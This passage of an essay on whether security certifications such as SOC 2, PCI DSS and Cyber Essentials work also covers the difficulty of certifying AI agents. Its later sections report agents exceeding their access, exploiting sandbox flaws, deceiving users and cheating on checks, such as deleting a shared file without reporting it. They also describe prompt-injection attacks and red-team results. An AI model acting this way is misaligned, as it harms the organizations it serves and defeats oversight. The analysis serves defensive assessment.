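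The main evidence is a Delve spreadsheet with links to customers' draft reports, which someone revealed to hundreds of customers by email in December 2025. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. Many also shared the same grammatical mistakes. Separately, DeepDelver studied web pages where Delve's customers described their security and reported that 321 of 322 listed identical controls. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accounting commentator Oliver found this hard to reconcile with Delve's promise of customized programs.

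Shared wording in descriptions is weak evidence of fraud, since companies that use the same software may well adopt the same policies. The test results are harder to explain this way. DeepDelver says all 259 Type 2 reports had identical tests and conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word ("because there no security incidents reported"). According to all 259, none of the company's customers had ended their contracts during the period, so the accountant couldn't test whether the company deleted departing customers' data. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about two in a million.

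DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the tests, their results and the accountant's final opinion before the customer had supplied its signature, the description of its business or its network diagram. An accountant can prepare a list of tests in advance, but can't honestly report the results for a system that nobody has described yet.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company conducts audits or issues reports. It says the platform gives customers a draft to edit, and licensed accountants then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It also says that customers may choose their own accountant and that the accountants supply the templates. Delve adds that standard frameworks produce similar reports, and that its ready-made board minutes and policies were starting points for customers to revise.

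This defense depends on whether the final reports differed from the drafts. DeepDelver compared leaked drafts with reports that customers later received or published, and says the text was the same apart from an added digital signature. If that is true of most of the reports, the accountants either changed nothing after testing or did no real testing. Delve could rebut the charge by having its accountants show their working papers, with the samples they drew for each customer, but its published replies don't include any of these papers.

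DeepDelver also alleges that nearly all of Delve's recent customers went to two accounting firms that Delve presented as American but that operated from India. Being in India wouldn't make an audit worse, but misleading customers about it would be serious. Delve says its network consists of established, accredited firms that other platforms also use.

DeepDelver's experience suggests why a customer might not ask many questions. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000 for SOC 2. When the company threatened to go to a competitor, Delve lowered the price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 audit and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Spending the whole $6,000 on the penetration test would have covered only $30 an hour and left nothing for the two audits. DeepDelver says the test never took place. The company also adopted policies it knew were inaccurate,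 because it didn't have time to rewrite them. It was partly at fault, and it had reason to put most of the blame on Delve.

Delve changed its tone in April, when Kaushik apologized in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* for inconveniencing customers and wrote that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. Delve offered free new audits, removed some accounting firms from its network and stopped all automation involved in the audit process. Kaushik also accused the anonymous source of buying the product under false pretenses, stealing data and running a smear campaign. Theft wouldn't make the reports genuine, and Kaushik described the data as Delve's own audit spreadsheet, which is evidence that the leak is authentic. The remedies suggest that Delve had lost confidence in some of the accounting firms it worked with, though they aren't an admission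 of fraud.

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". The affair has also reached the courts through a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires people to help train AI. Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, links the breach to LiteLLM, an open-source program, in *Mercor Data Breach*. According to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, one lawsuit also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve, which had certified the maker's compliance. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* lists a class action against Delve in a California federal court on April 21, which may be the same case. Even if the plaintiffs proved the certification was worthless, they would probably still have to show that it contributed to the breach.

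*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS, 2026) advises Delve's customers to treat a control as unproven if someone wrote the conclusion before the testing ended. It advises everyone else to pick five to ten controls at random from their own security claims and check that each has current evidence. A buyer could ask a vendor to do the same, and a vendor with real controls should be able to answer within a day or two.

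### The accountants check each other

The AICPA's magazine warned about template reports and unrealistic deadlines in February, a month before DeepDelver's post. In April, the AICPA published ethics guidance telling accountants who deal with platform companies to look closely at any contract term that shifts professional judgment or access to evidence to the platform.

The accounting profession checks its own work mainly through peer review, in which one firm examines another's engagements and quality controls, usually about every three years. The reviewer gives a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) examined the public records of 261 firms that issue SOC 2 reports. Of these, 193 showed a clean pass, 31 kept their result hidden, nine had never completed a review, and four had failed. A hidden result isn't a sign of failure, because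 results are confidential by default. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, a compliance platform that recommends its own list of accountants, so the company benefits if readers distrust other accountants.

The timing is a bigger weakness, because a new firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it joins the program. A firm that signed 40 reports a month would issue 720 before another accountant looked at any of them.

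Reviewers could also miss copied reports by reading them one at a time, since a report based on a template can look sound on its own. In May 2026, the AICPA therefore told reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a reviewer who finds unreasonably short timelines or other warning signs may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners at the firm. The reviewer then checks whether the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across those engagements. If the firm hasn't adapted its work to each client, the reviewer will probably conclude that the engagements violate professional standards, and the firm may have to let an outsider check its work.

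From June 1, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms with SOC 2 practices and contact the lead reviewers early. The AICPA also has specialists re-examine some of the reviewers' conclusions, under a program that dates from the mid-2010s. It is considering a quality center whose members could display a badge.

These measures should catch the crudest copying. They would be less effective against a platform that automatically varied the wording of each report, because the reviewer would have to ask for the underlying evidence and check whether anyone had tested it. Peer review also can't do much about people who sign reports without a license. Pawlicki says they are breaking state law, so enforcement is up to the states.

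### What small vendors get out of it

The best argument for SOC 2 is that it makes small companies do basic security work they would otherwise put off. Rubbinaccio says many of Secureframe's customers have never had a SOC 2 audit and are building a security program from nothing. When a company with 15 employees prepares for an honest examination, someone may write down for the first time who can read the customer database, or notice that a former contractor still has a password. The exceptions the accountant reports can then show the company what to fix. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, says companies that care about security don't want findings but see them as a chance to improve.

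The people making this argument sell SOC 2 services, and they don't say how many controls their customers added. But a critic's account gives the argument some support. DeepDelver describes the Delve process as mostly fake, yet says that each employee at the company spent about two hours on it, securing a laptop, starting a background check and taking security training.

Quite a few of the company's customers had never opened the report, but some read it and asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The company had no honest answer and lost several deals. It then began more serious work, putting the missing controls in place by hand with an outside security adviser.

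## Are certified organizations more secure?

DeepDelver's company improved its security after customers questioned its SOC 2 report, but one case can't show whether certified vendors in general have fewer breaches. The evidence on that is thin for all three large schemes, consisting mainly of agencies' opinions about FedRAMP, comparisons among products that all had Common Criteria certificates, and claims by people who sell SOC 2 services. None of it compares certified vendors with similar uncertified ones. More generally, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues wrote in *Compliance Cautions* (2020) that the actual efficacy of security standards "is not well understood". Researchers have learned more from simpler schemes, such as privacy seals for websites, security scans for online shops and a British certificate for basic security.

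### Why breach counts can mislead

Suppose 500 careful companies each have a 2% chance of a breach in a year, and 500 careless ones each have a 10% chance. Four-fifths of the careful companies and one-fifth of the careless ones get a certificate, which doesn't affect their risk. The certified group then has 18 breaches among 500 companies, or 3.6%, and the uncertified group has 42, or 8.4%. Certified companies look more than twice as safe because careful companies were more likely to apply.

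This selection effect matters less to a buyer than to a government. A buyer wants to know which vendor is safer and may not care why, so the certificate is useful in this example. A government that made all 1,000 companies get certified would prevent no breaches, and the certificate would no longer help buyers tell vendors apart.

Other distortions can make certified companies look worse. A company with good logs might notice 80 of 100 intrusions while a company without them notices 40, so the first reports twice as many. Companies also buy security after a breach, so the certified group includes some recent victims. And many companies don't disclose breaches if they can avoid it.

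The best way to avoid selection bias is to study companies that had to certify regardless of how careful they were. Such cases are rare, so most researchers have measured something they could observe themselves instead of counting breaches.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

A website's treatment of its visitors is fairly easy to observe from outside. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used this to study TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy seal, which Microsoft and eBay both displayed. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each program it found on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and disclosed this.)

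Among the popular websites in the study, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measures, compared with 2.5% of the roughly 528,000 without one. The difference persisted after Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type. It was smaller but still statistically significant when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

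TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected an early version of these findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed on average, and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements may be true, but they are weak evidence against the findings, since a site can rewrite its privacy policy and still send junk mail.

TRUSTe's better defense is that SiteAdvisor tested things the seal didn't cover. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share email addresses with others, and an address given to it received 485 different messages a week. A seal for honest disclosure could be accurate for such a site. Edelman answered that ordinary users take a seal as a sign of good business practices in general. If so, the study shows that the seal misled people about what they cared about, though not necessarily that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. But TRUSTe's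 enforcement doesn't inspire confidence, because it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required a single member to change its practices as a result.

Edelman didn't claim that the seal made websites worse. The likelier explanation is the one in the signaling example, where careless vendors buy a badge because it is cheap and customers believe it. The history fits. TRUSTe had 28 members in January 1998, and none was untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were. (Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behavior, so the trend is approximate.)

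BBBOnLine, a stricter rival to TRUSTe run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It reviewed each applicant in detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in the study were untrustworthy, about 1%. At the rate for uncertified sites, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and there would be about a 7% chance of seeing three or fewer. This is weak evidence that sites with the stricter seal were more trustworthy than uncertified ones, and fairly good evidence that the seal didn't attract bad sites the way TRUSTe's did.

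### What do payment-card scanners catch?

Every shop that takes payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of rules from the major card brands. Large merchants may need an auditor on site. Most small online shops only fill in a questionnaire and pay a scanning company to probe their website from outside every three months.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, 2020) tested the scanning companies by building a realistic online shop with 35 planted flaws. A scanner could in principle find 29 of them from outside, and the rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those 29 before getting a certificate. The researchers ordered scans from six services, fixed only what each service insisted on, and repeated the scans until the shop passed.

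All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The strictest left seven of the 29 flaws in place, and the most lenient left 25. More expensive scans weren't reliably stricter. A service that charged $250 a year left 15 flaws, and one that charged $2,995 left 18. None of the six noticed that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption.

Some of this was a failure of skill, since several of the planted flaws are hard to find from outside, but some was leniency. All six services detected that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database. Under the scanning guidelines, that is an automatic failure, yet only two services made the researchers fix it. The other four listed the problem in their reports and still issued the certificate. Like the assessors in the larger schemes, the scanning services depend on clients who want to pass.

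Four of the six services were on the card industry's approved list, so they had themselves passed a supervised test. But a company can tune its scanner to a test it has seen before. The council that runs the standard told the researchers that it keeps changing the test for this reason, and that it warns or removes scanning companies after complaints from merchants.

The researchers then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 live websites that took card payments. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, and 43% had two or more. The sites were less exposed than the 86% suggests, because the most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was a missing integrity check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which an attacker can exploit only by first tampering with such a script. Still, 14% of the sites sent sensitive information unencrypted and 9% ran a vulnerable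 version of remote-login software.

The live measurements are weaker evidence than the experiment. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they didn't confirm it. They also had no sites outside the card rules to compare with, and uncertified shops might be even less secure. In the experiment, the researchers knew exactly which flaws were present when they received each certificate.

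### Flaws that survive full compliance

An honest and skillful assessor can still certify an insecure organization if the standard has gaps. Target, the American retailer, passed a PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, and that November thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from it. One breach can't show whether the standard or the assessment was at fault, so Stevens and colleagues examined the standards separately from the assessors.

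Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience examined what could still go wrong if an organization followed every line of a security standard perfectly. They divided up three American standards: the tax agency's rules for protecting tax data, PCI DSS, and part of the rules for the electric grid. At least three of them read each standard line by line. They found 148 problems, of which 81 were in the tax rules, 46 in PCI DSS and 21 in the grid rules.

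Many problems were omissions. The tax rules described how to restore a system from backups after an attack but didn't include checking that the backups were clean, so technicians could reinstall the attacker's software. Organizations had to keep an inventory of their devices but didn't have to compare it with their purchases, so an intruder's device could end up in the inventory.

Some rules made security worse. The tax agency required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down. Under PCI DSS, an assessor performed certain extra checks only if the merchant had automated monitoring, so removing the monitoring was the safest way to pass. Under the grid rules, a power company could be fined for a weakness it found and reported after checking more than the rules required, which gave companies a reason not to look.

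The researchers asked four compliance experts, each familiar with one of the standards, to judge 49 of the problems. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three. All four had seen auditors use the documents as line-by-line checklists.

Agreement varied by standard. For the tax rules and PCI DSS, the experts confirmed 35 of 40. The expert on the grid rules, who had helped write many of them, confirmed only one specific problem and one broader trend, and called seven plausible. He pointed out that other documents in the same set fill some of the gaps. New York City's cybersecurity agency, where two of the experts worked, had closed other gaps on its own initiative, for example with software that raised an alert whenever a new device joined the network. An organization may therefore be safer than the standard requires, but a buyer can't tell from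 the certificate whether it is.

The study did not measure how many breaches these standards prevent, and a standard with 81 holes could still be much better than no standard. But such holes explain how a company can earn certification honestly and remain exposed. Getting a flaw in a standard fixed also took persistence. The card industry's council changed one rule after hearing from the researchers, but the researchers tried nine times to contact the tax agency and received only automated replies.

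### The case for Cyber Essentials

The most favorable evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in 2014 to protect organizations from common, unsophisticated attacks. It covers firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organization assesses itself and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the organization's systems.

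*Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such and colleagues, 2015), a Lancaster University study, tested the five controls against 200 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet. The controls mitigated 99% of them, and none were mitigated without the controls, according to the government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024).

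The 99% presumably includes partial protection, since *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) reports that the controls completely mitigated 131 of the 200, or about 66%. The later study by the Lancaster group, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such and colleagues, 2019), found the same pattern across 20 small and medium-sized companies and 137 vulnerabilities. The controls fully mitigated 69% of the vulnerabilities, partly mitigated 29%, and did not mitigate 1.5%.

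These are good results for five basic measures, but they describe controls that are in place and working, and don't show how many certified organizations keep them that way for a year. They also concern the attacks the scheme was designed for, which are carried out remotely with widely available tools. The 2024 study of real incidents found that the controls could stop ransomware early on, but that organizations needed further measures, such as backups, against attackers who got deeper into a network. According to *Mind the security gap*, several prominent British organizations held the certificate when attackers broke in.

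Insurance claims come closer to measuring actual harm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps run Cyber Essentials, said in its 2023 annual review that certified organizations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. NCSC later said they were 92% less likely to make a claim. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that a government minister quoted the 92% figure and concluded that "Cyber Essentials is working".

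The 92% figure comes from organizations with an interest in it. The NCSC promotes the scheme, and the data comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. Selection probably accounts for part of the difference too. Only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations held a certificate in February 2024, so the certified ones are an unusual group.

For selection to explain the whole gap, though, uncertified organizations would have to be about 12 times as likely to claim even without the scheme. That seems like a lot for companies buying the same kind of insurance. Some certified companies may also forget that they have a free policy, or not bother to claim for a small loss. The gap is so large that the scheme probably prevents some incidents, but the figure is a poor guide to how many.

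One case avoids the selection problem. The wealth manager St. James's Place required more than 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, so careless firms had to certify along with careful ones. NCSC, which owns the scheme, reports that security incidents fell by about 80%. But this is a single before-and-after comparison, and the firms may have made other changes at the same time. If a few bad months prompted the requirement, incidents would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

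The government's 2024 evaluation didn't measure attacks, because Pye Tait Consulting reasoned that they may be rare at any one organization and that victims may not disclose them. Instead, it surveyed 606 organizations that held or had held the certificate and 516 that never had. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, but the organizations without certificates were about as confident in their own security. The evaluators attributed this to overconfidence. That may be right, but if so, the certified organizations' confidence is weak evidence too.

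The survey also strongly suggests that organizations already inclined toward good security were the ones that chose to get certified. Pye Tait Consulting asked certified organizations how fully they would have put each control in place without the scheme, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. If these answers are accurate, the scheme changed very little. The evaluators suspected that organizations were overstating what they would have done, and the interviews give some reason to agree. One large company said that preparing for certification led it to notice 500 to 600 machines that were near the end of their supported lives and that nobody had been monitoring.

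### ISO 27001

ISO 27001 certifies how an organization manages security. The organization identifies its risks, decides which controls to use, assigns responsibility for them and reviews the results. An outside auditor checks that this management system exists and operates. The standard is much broader than Cyber Essentials but less prescriptive.

Some research on the standard's effects looks at companies' finances. For example, in a doctoral thesis, Podrecca reviewed the academic literature on the standard and carried out an event study of 143 companies listed in the United States. An event study examines what changes around a particular date, such as the day a company gets certified. Researchers often use share prices or profits because listed companies have to publish their accounts, while few publish a list of their breaches. Such a study can show whether certification is profitable,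 but higher profits are weak evidence of better security, because a certificate that wins customers will raise profits whether or not it prevents intrusions.

The British evaluation offers more direct evidence. Of the 53 organizations it surveyed that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. With so few organizations, the true share could easily be 30% or 55%. The answers also don't show that these organizations were unsafe, because an organization may have a good reason to handle a risk differently. Still, the five controls are very basic. Buyers probably assume that a vendor with an ISO 27001 certificate installs security updates on time, but apparently they can't rely on that.

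### Do specific, tested requirements work better?

Cyber Essentials has a short list of technical measures and the best reported results, so perhaps certificates work when they require a few specific measures and someone checks them directly. Evidence from the other schemes only partly supports this.

| Scheme | What it requires | How someone checks | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Mainly a privacy policy and disclosure | Mostly the site's own assessment | Members twice as likely to be untrustworthy |
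| BBBOnLine | About three dozen rules on privacy policies and practices | Detailed review of each applicant | Members slightly better, possibly by chance |
| PCI DSS scans | Absence of specific technical flaws | Automated probing from outside | All six services certified a flawed shop |
| Cyber Essentials | Five technical controls | Reviewed self-assessment; Plus adds testing | Far fewer claims and incidents, from interested sources |
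| ISO 27001 | A system for managing risk | Audit of that system | 42% of 53 holders lacked some basic controls |

The payment-card scans are the main evidence against this explanation. The requirements were specific, many had severity scores, and the scanners checked them directly. The certificates were still unreliable because the services missed flaws or let them pass. Common Criteria laboratories tested chips far more thoroughly than any website scanner and still certified the ones with the ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws. Basic Cyber Essentials doesn't fit the explanation either, since it relies on self-assessment but the scheme's insurance figures are good. BBBOnLine did better than TRUSTe with a list of rules that was longer but not especially technical, and with a reviewer who looked closely at each applicant.

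A careful and independent check therefore seems to matter at least as much as a specific standard. But specific requirements have a clear advantage, because outsiders can use them to test the checkers. Rahaman and colleagues could plant an expired encryption certificate or an exposed database and see who noticed, because the rules clearly prohibited both. Testing a SOC 2 accountant this way would be much harder, because the accountant has to judge whether a company's own controls are suitable, and a lenient accountant and a strict one could both defend their opinions.

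Careful checking is slow, which may explain why it is uncommon. BBBOnLine's reviews left it with a backlog of applicants. It had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman was writing, and it then closed the program to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau kept a separate seal for general reliability, which had about 50,000 members. It examined these members less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's holders.

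## Why are AI agents harder to certify than cloud services?

An assessor can examine much of an AI agent with methods that already work for cloud services. For the agent that pays a company's suppliers, these methods can show that its login and logs are in order, but not that it pays the right invoices. Testing can help check the payments, but the usual tests rely on assumptions that hold fairly well for a firewall and often fail for an agent.

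*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as having three parts. The model is the trained AI that decides what to do next. The harness is the software that carries out each decision and feeds the result back to the model, and the scaffold gives the model access to tools, such as the purchasing database and the bank. An assessor can read and test the harness and scaffold like other software. But the model's behavior comes from training, so the model contains no written rule that an assessor could read to learn which invoices it will pay.

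### Controls that carry over

The agent needs its own identity so that the bank can distinguish its payments from a clerk's and the company can switch it off without locking anyone else out. If four programs share a key, the log can't show which of them paid a supplier. Yet *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% use shared keys for them.

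The agent should also have least privilege, meaning only the access its job requires. It has to read purchase orders but shouldn't be able to change them, since an agent that can edit an order can make any invoice match. The company can also set a spending limit at the bank. An assessor can check both controls by logging in as the agent and trying to edit an order and to pay $5,001 when the limit is $5,000.

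Logging also carries over well from cloud services to AI agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived their users. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had been doing it.

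Searching an AI agent's records thoroughly is hard. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic had found them by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. According to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. The fourth incident dated from January, so the evidence had been in the logs for about seven months before Anthropic found it.

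Isolation means keeping the agent out of systems it doesn't need. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in the recent internal tests it reviewed, no model broke through its sandbox, a closed test environment, to reach forbidden outside systems, but models did exploit mistakes in how people had set up the sandboxes. Cloud assessors already look for such mistakes, and repeated automated checks like those in FedRAMP 20x could probably find many of them.

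Incident response needs some adjustment for AI agents. If one agent falls for a fake invoice, every copy with the same model and setup will probably fall for it too, whereas if a clerk falls for one, the other clerks may still catch the next. The company may have to stop all its copies at once and warn the vendor, whose other customers are exposed to the same trick.

Cloud certificates could cover all these controls with modest additions. But as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do.

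### The same invoice can get different answers

An assessor who tests a firewall's encryption settings today can expect the same result tomorrow. The invoice agent might query a mismatched total on Monday and pay an identical invoice on Tuesday, because a model's output is usually partly random. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. A company needs reliability from an agent that pays its suppliers, and a sales demonstration shows only capability. Models are also sensitive to small changes in wording, so the agent may treat two equivalent invoices differently because one uses "amount due" and the other "please remit".

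The agent's surroundings can change its behavior as well. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on when agents cheat on a task to pass an automated check. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and no teammate had submitted anything yet, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

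These tasks didn't involve payments, so the percentages won't apply to invoices. But an agent that behaves well alone in a laboratory might behave worse at a company where it can read how other agents cleared their queues. An assessor would have to test it in that setting too.

### How much do clean trials prove?

Because the agent's behavior varies, an assessor has to estimate how often it fails. Suppose it has the same probability *p* of paying wrongly on every invoice, and each invoice is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. An assessor who sees *n* clean trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate the assessor can't rule out:

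*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Wrong payments a day at that rate, with 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 1,130 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But passing all 25 tests gives a buyer no statistical basis for assuming that it is. To be equally confident that the agent would make at most one wrong payment a year, a company would need about 11 million trials without an error.

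SOC 2 accountants also draw small samples, but they may be sampling from only 60 employee departures a year, while a busy agent can make 10,000 payments a day. A clerk who handles 100 invoices a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong makes one mistake every two working weeks. An agent with the same error rate, or a somewhat lower one, would still make several wrong payments a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how large the payments are and how soon someone notices the errors.

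### Invoices written to deceive

The formula also assumes that the test invoices are representative of the ones the agent will receive. If an assessor picks 3,000 invoices at random from last year's inbox, that assumption is reasonable for honest mistakes, because suppliers will probably make the same kinds of mistakes next year. It fails for fraud, because a fraudster can choose to send invoices unlike last year's.

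An ordinary accounting program stores the text of an invoice without executing it. If text does run as a command, programmers treat this as a bug and can usually fix it. An agent's model receives both the company's instructions and a supplier's invoice as text, with no reliable barrier between them. This allows an attack called prompt injection, in which the agent follows a sentence planted in the invoice as though the company had written it. The sentence might say, for example, that the supplier has changed banks.

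Suppose only one in a million possible invoices would fool the agent. A random sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including one, so the agent will almost certainly pass. But an attacker who can rent the same model can test thousands of versions of an invoice in private and send only the one that works. The assessor's 0.1% limit on the error rate was correct for invoices like those in the sample, yet the agent might pay nearly every invoice this attacker sends.

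A recent case shows how far a security test's results can differ from what a new attack achieves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's approval. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test how well this mode resists prompt injection. According to Heaton's *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026), the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

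If the firm's 720 runs had been independent and representative, they would have ruled out an attack success rate above about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario have a lot in common, so 72 may be a fairer sample size, which would rule out only rates above about 4%. Neither calculation covers an attack unlike any of the 72 scenarios. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic replied that the behavior is working as designed. If the vendor and the researcher disagree about whether this is a failure, a certificate would also need to define failure.

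### What public contests find

Paying many strangers to attack AI agents can make tests less predictable. In spring 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful agent behaviors, and about 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The company relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

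The next contest, in November, drew 4,508 people and 5.7 million attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. These rates cover both prompt injections and jailbreaks, in which the user tries to talk a model out of its rules. The models and targets also differ between contests, so the fall from 3.4% to 2.8% is weak evidence of progress.

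Even a 0.3% success rate is still a risk, because an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding against the most resistant model after about 230 attempts and a 95% chance after 1,000. A company would probably notice 1,000 strange invoices in its inbox, but it wouldn't see attempts the attacker made in private.

The contest also suggests that a small team of assessors can miss vulnerabilities. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, broke any model. A team of three participants picked at random would have had about a 40% chance of including no one who had broken a model. Professional testers presumably do better, but a buyer still learns little when a few of them fail to break an agent.

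### Cheating without an attacker

An agent can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its tracker, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An invoice agent told to clear the queue by the end of the month could similarly mark disputed invoices as settled.

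The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

Differences this large are useful to a buyer, but small ones may not be. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from a model that cheats in 6% of runs. The scenarios presumably give agents more opportunities to cheat than routine invoices would, so the scores don't predict how often a company's agent will cheat.

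Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train models on them. It covers the cost of the public tests itself and has written rules on conflicts of interest, although AI developers also buy private evaluations from it. That is better than having each vendor pay for its own result, but the company still has reason to stay on good terms with the developers it ranks.

A model that scores well on honesty won't necessarily score well on security. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection, although OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on the cheating test. Prompt injection attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time, apparently when attackers had up to 15 attempts. If a certificate covered only one of these weaknesses, a buyer would still have to guess about the other.

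### The agent changes after the test

A test result can quickly go out of date, as Gray Swan's latest reports on two Google models show. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs in a report dated November 12, 2026, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% in a report dated six days later. A vendor that switched its invoice agent from Neon to Hydrogen to save money would have more than doubled this cheating rate. The tracker lists five new models from Google and OpenAI in the nine days to November 18.

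Cloud software also changes every week, and no certification scheme handles this well. But an engineer who changes how a cloud service stores files can usually list the affected functions, and an assessor can retest those. A new model can change every decision an agent makes, and the engineer has no list of the differences. A one-line edit to the agent's instructions, such as "clear all overdue invoices today", might also affect many decisions.

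The parts of an AI agent often belong to different companies. An AI developer may update the model, the agent's vendor may rewrite its instructions, and the customer may connect the agent to a new bank. Any of them could make the test results out of date without telling the others, so a certificate would need to specify which changes require new tests.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, compared 13 frameworks for auditing AI and found that the frameworks relied on documents and lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that agents require. They also proposed their own framework, which scored well on a benchmark they designed, so their ranking is somewhat less reliable. Their criticism of relying on documents is still plausible because it closely matches FedRAMP's reasons for replacing its security plans.

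### When the agent recognizes a test

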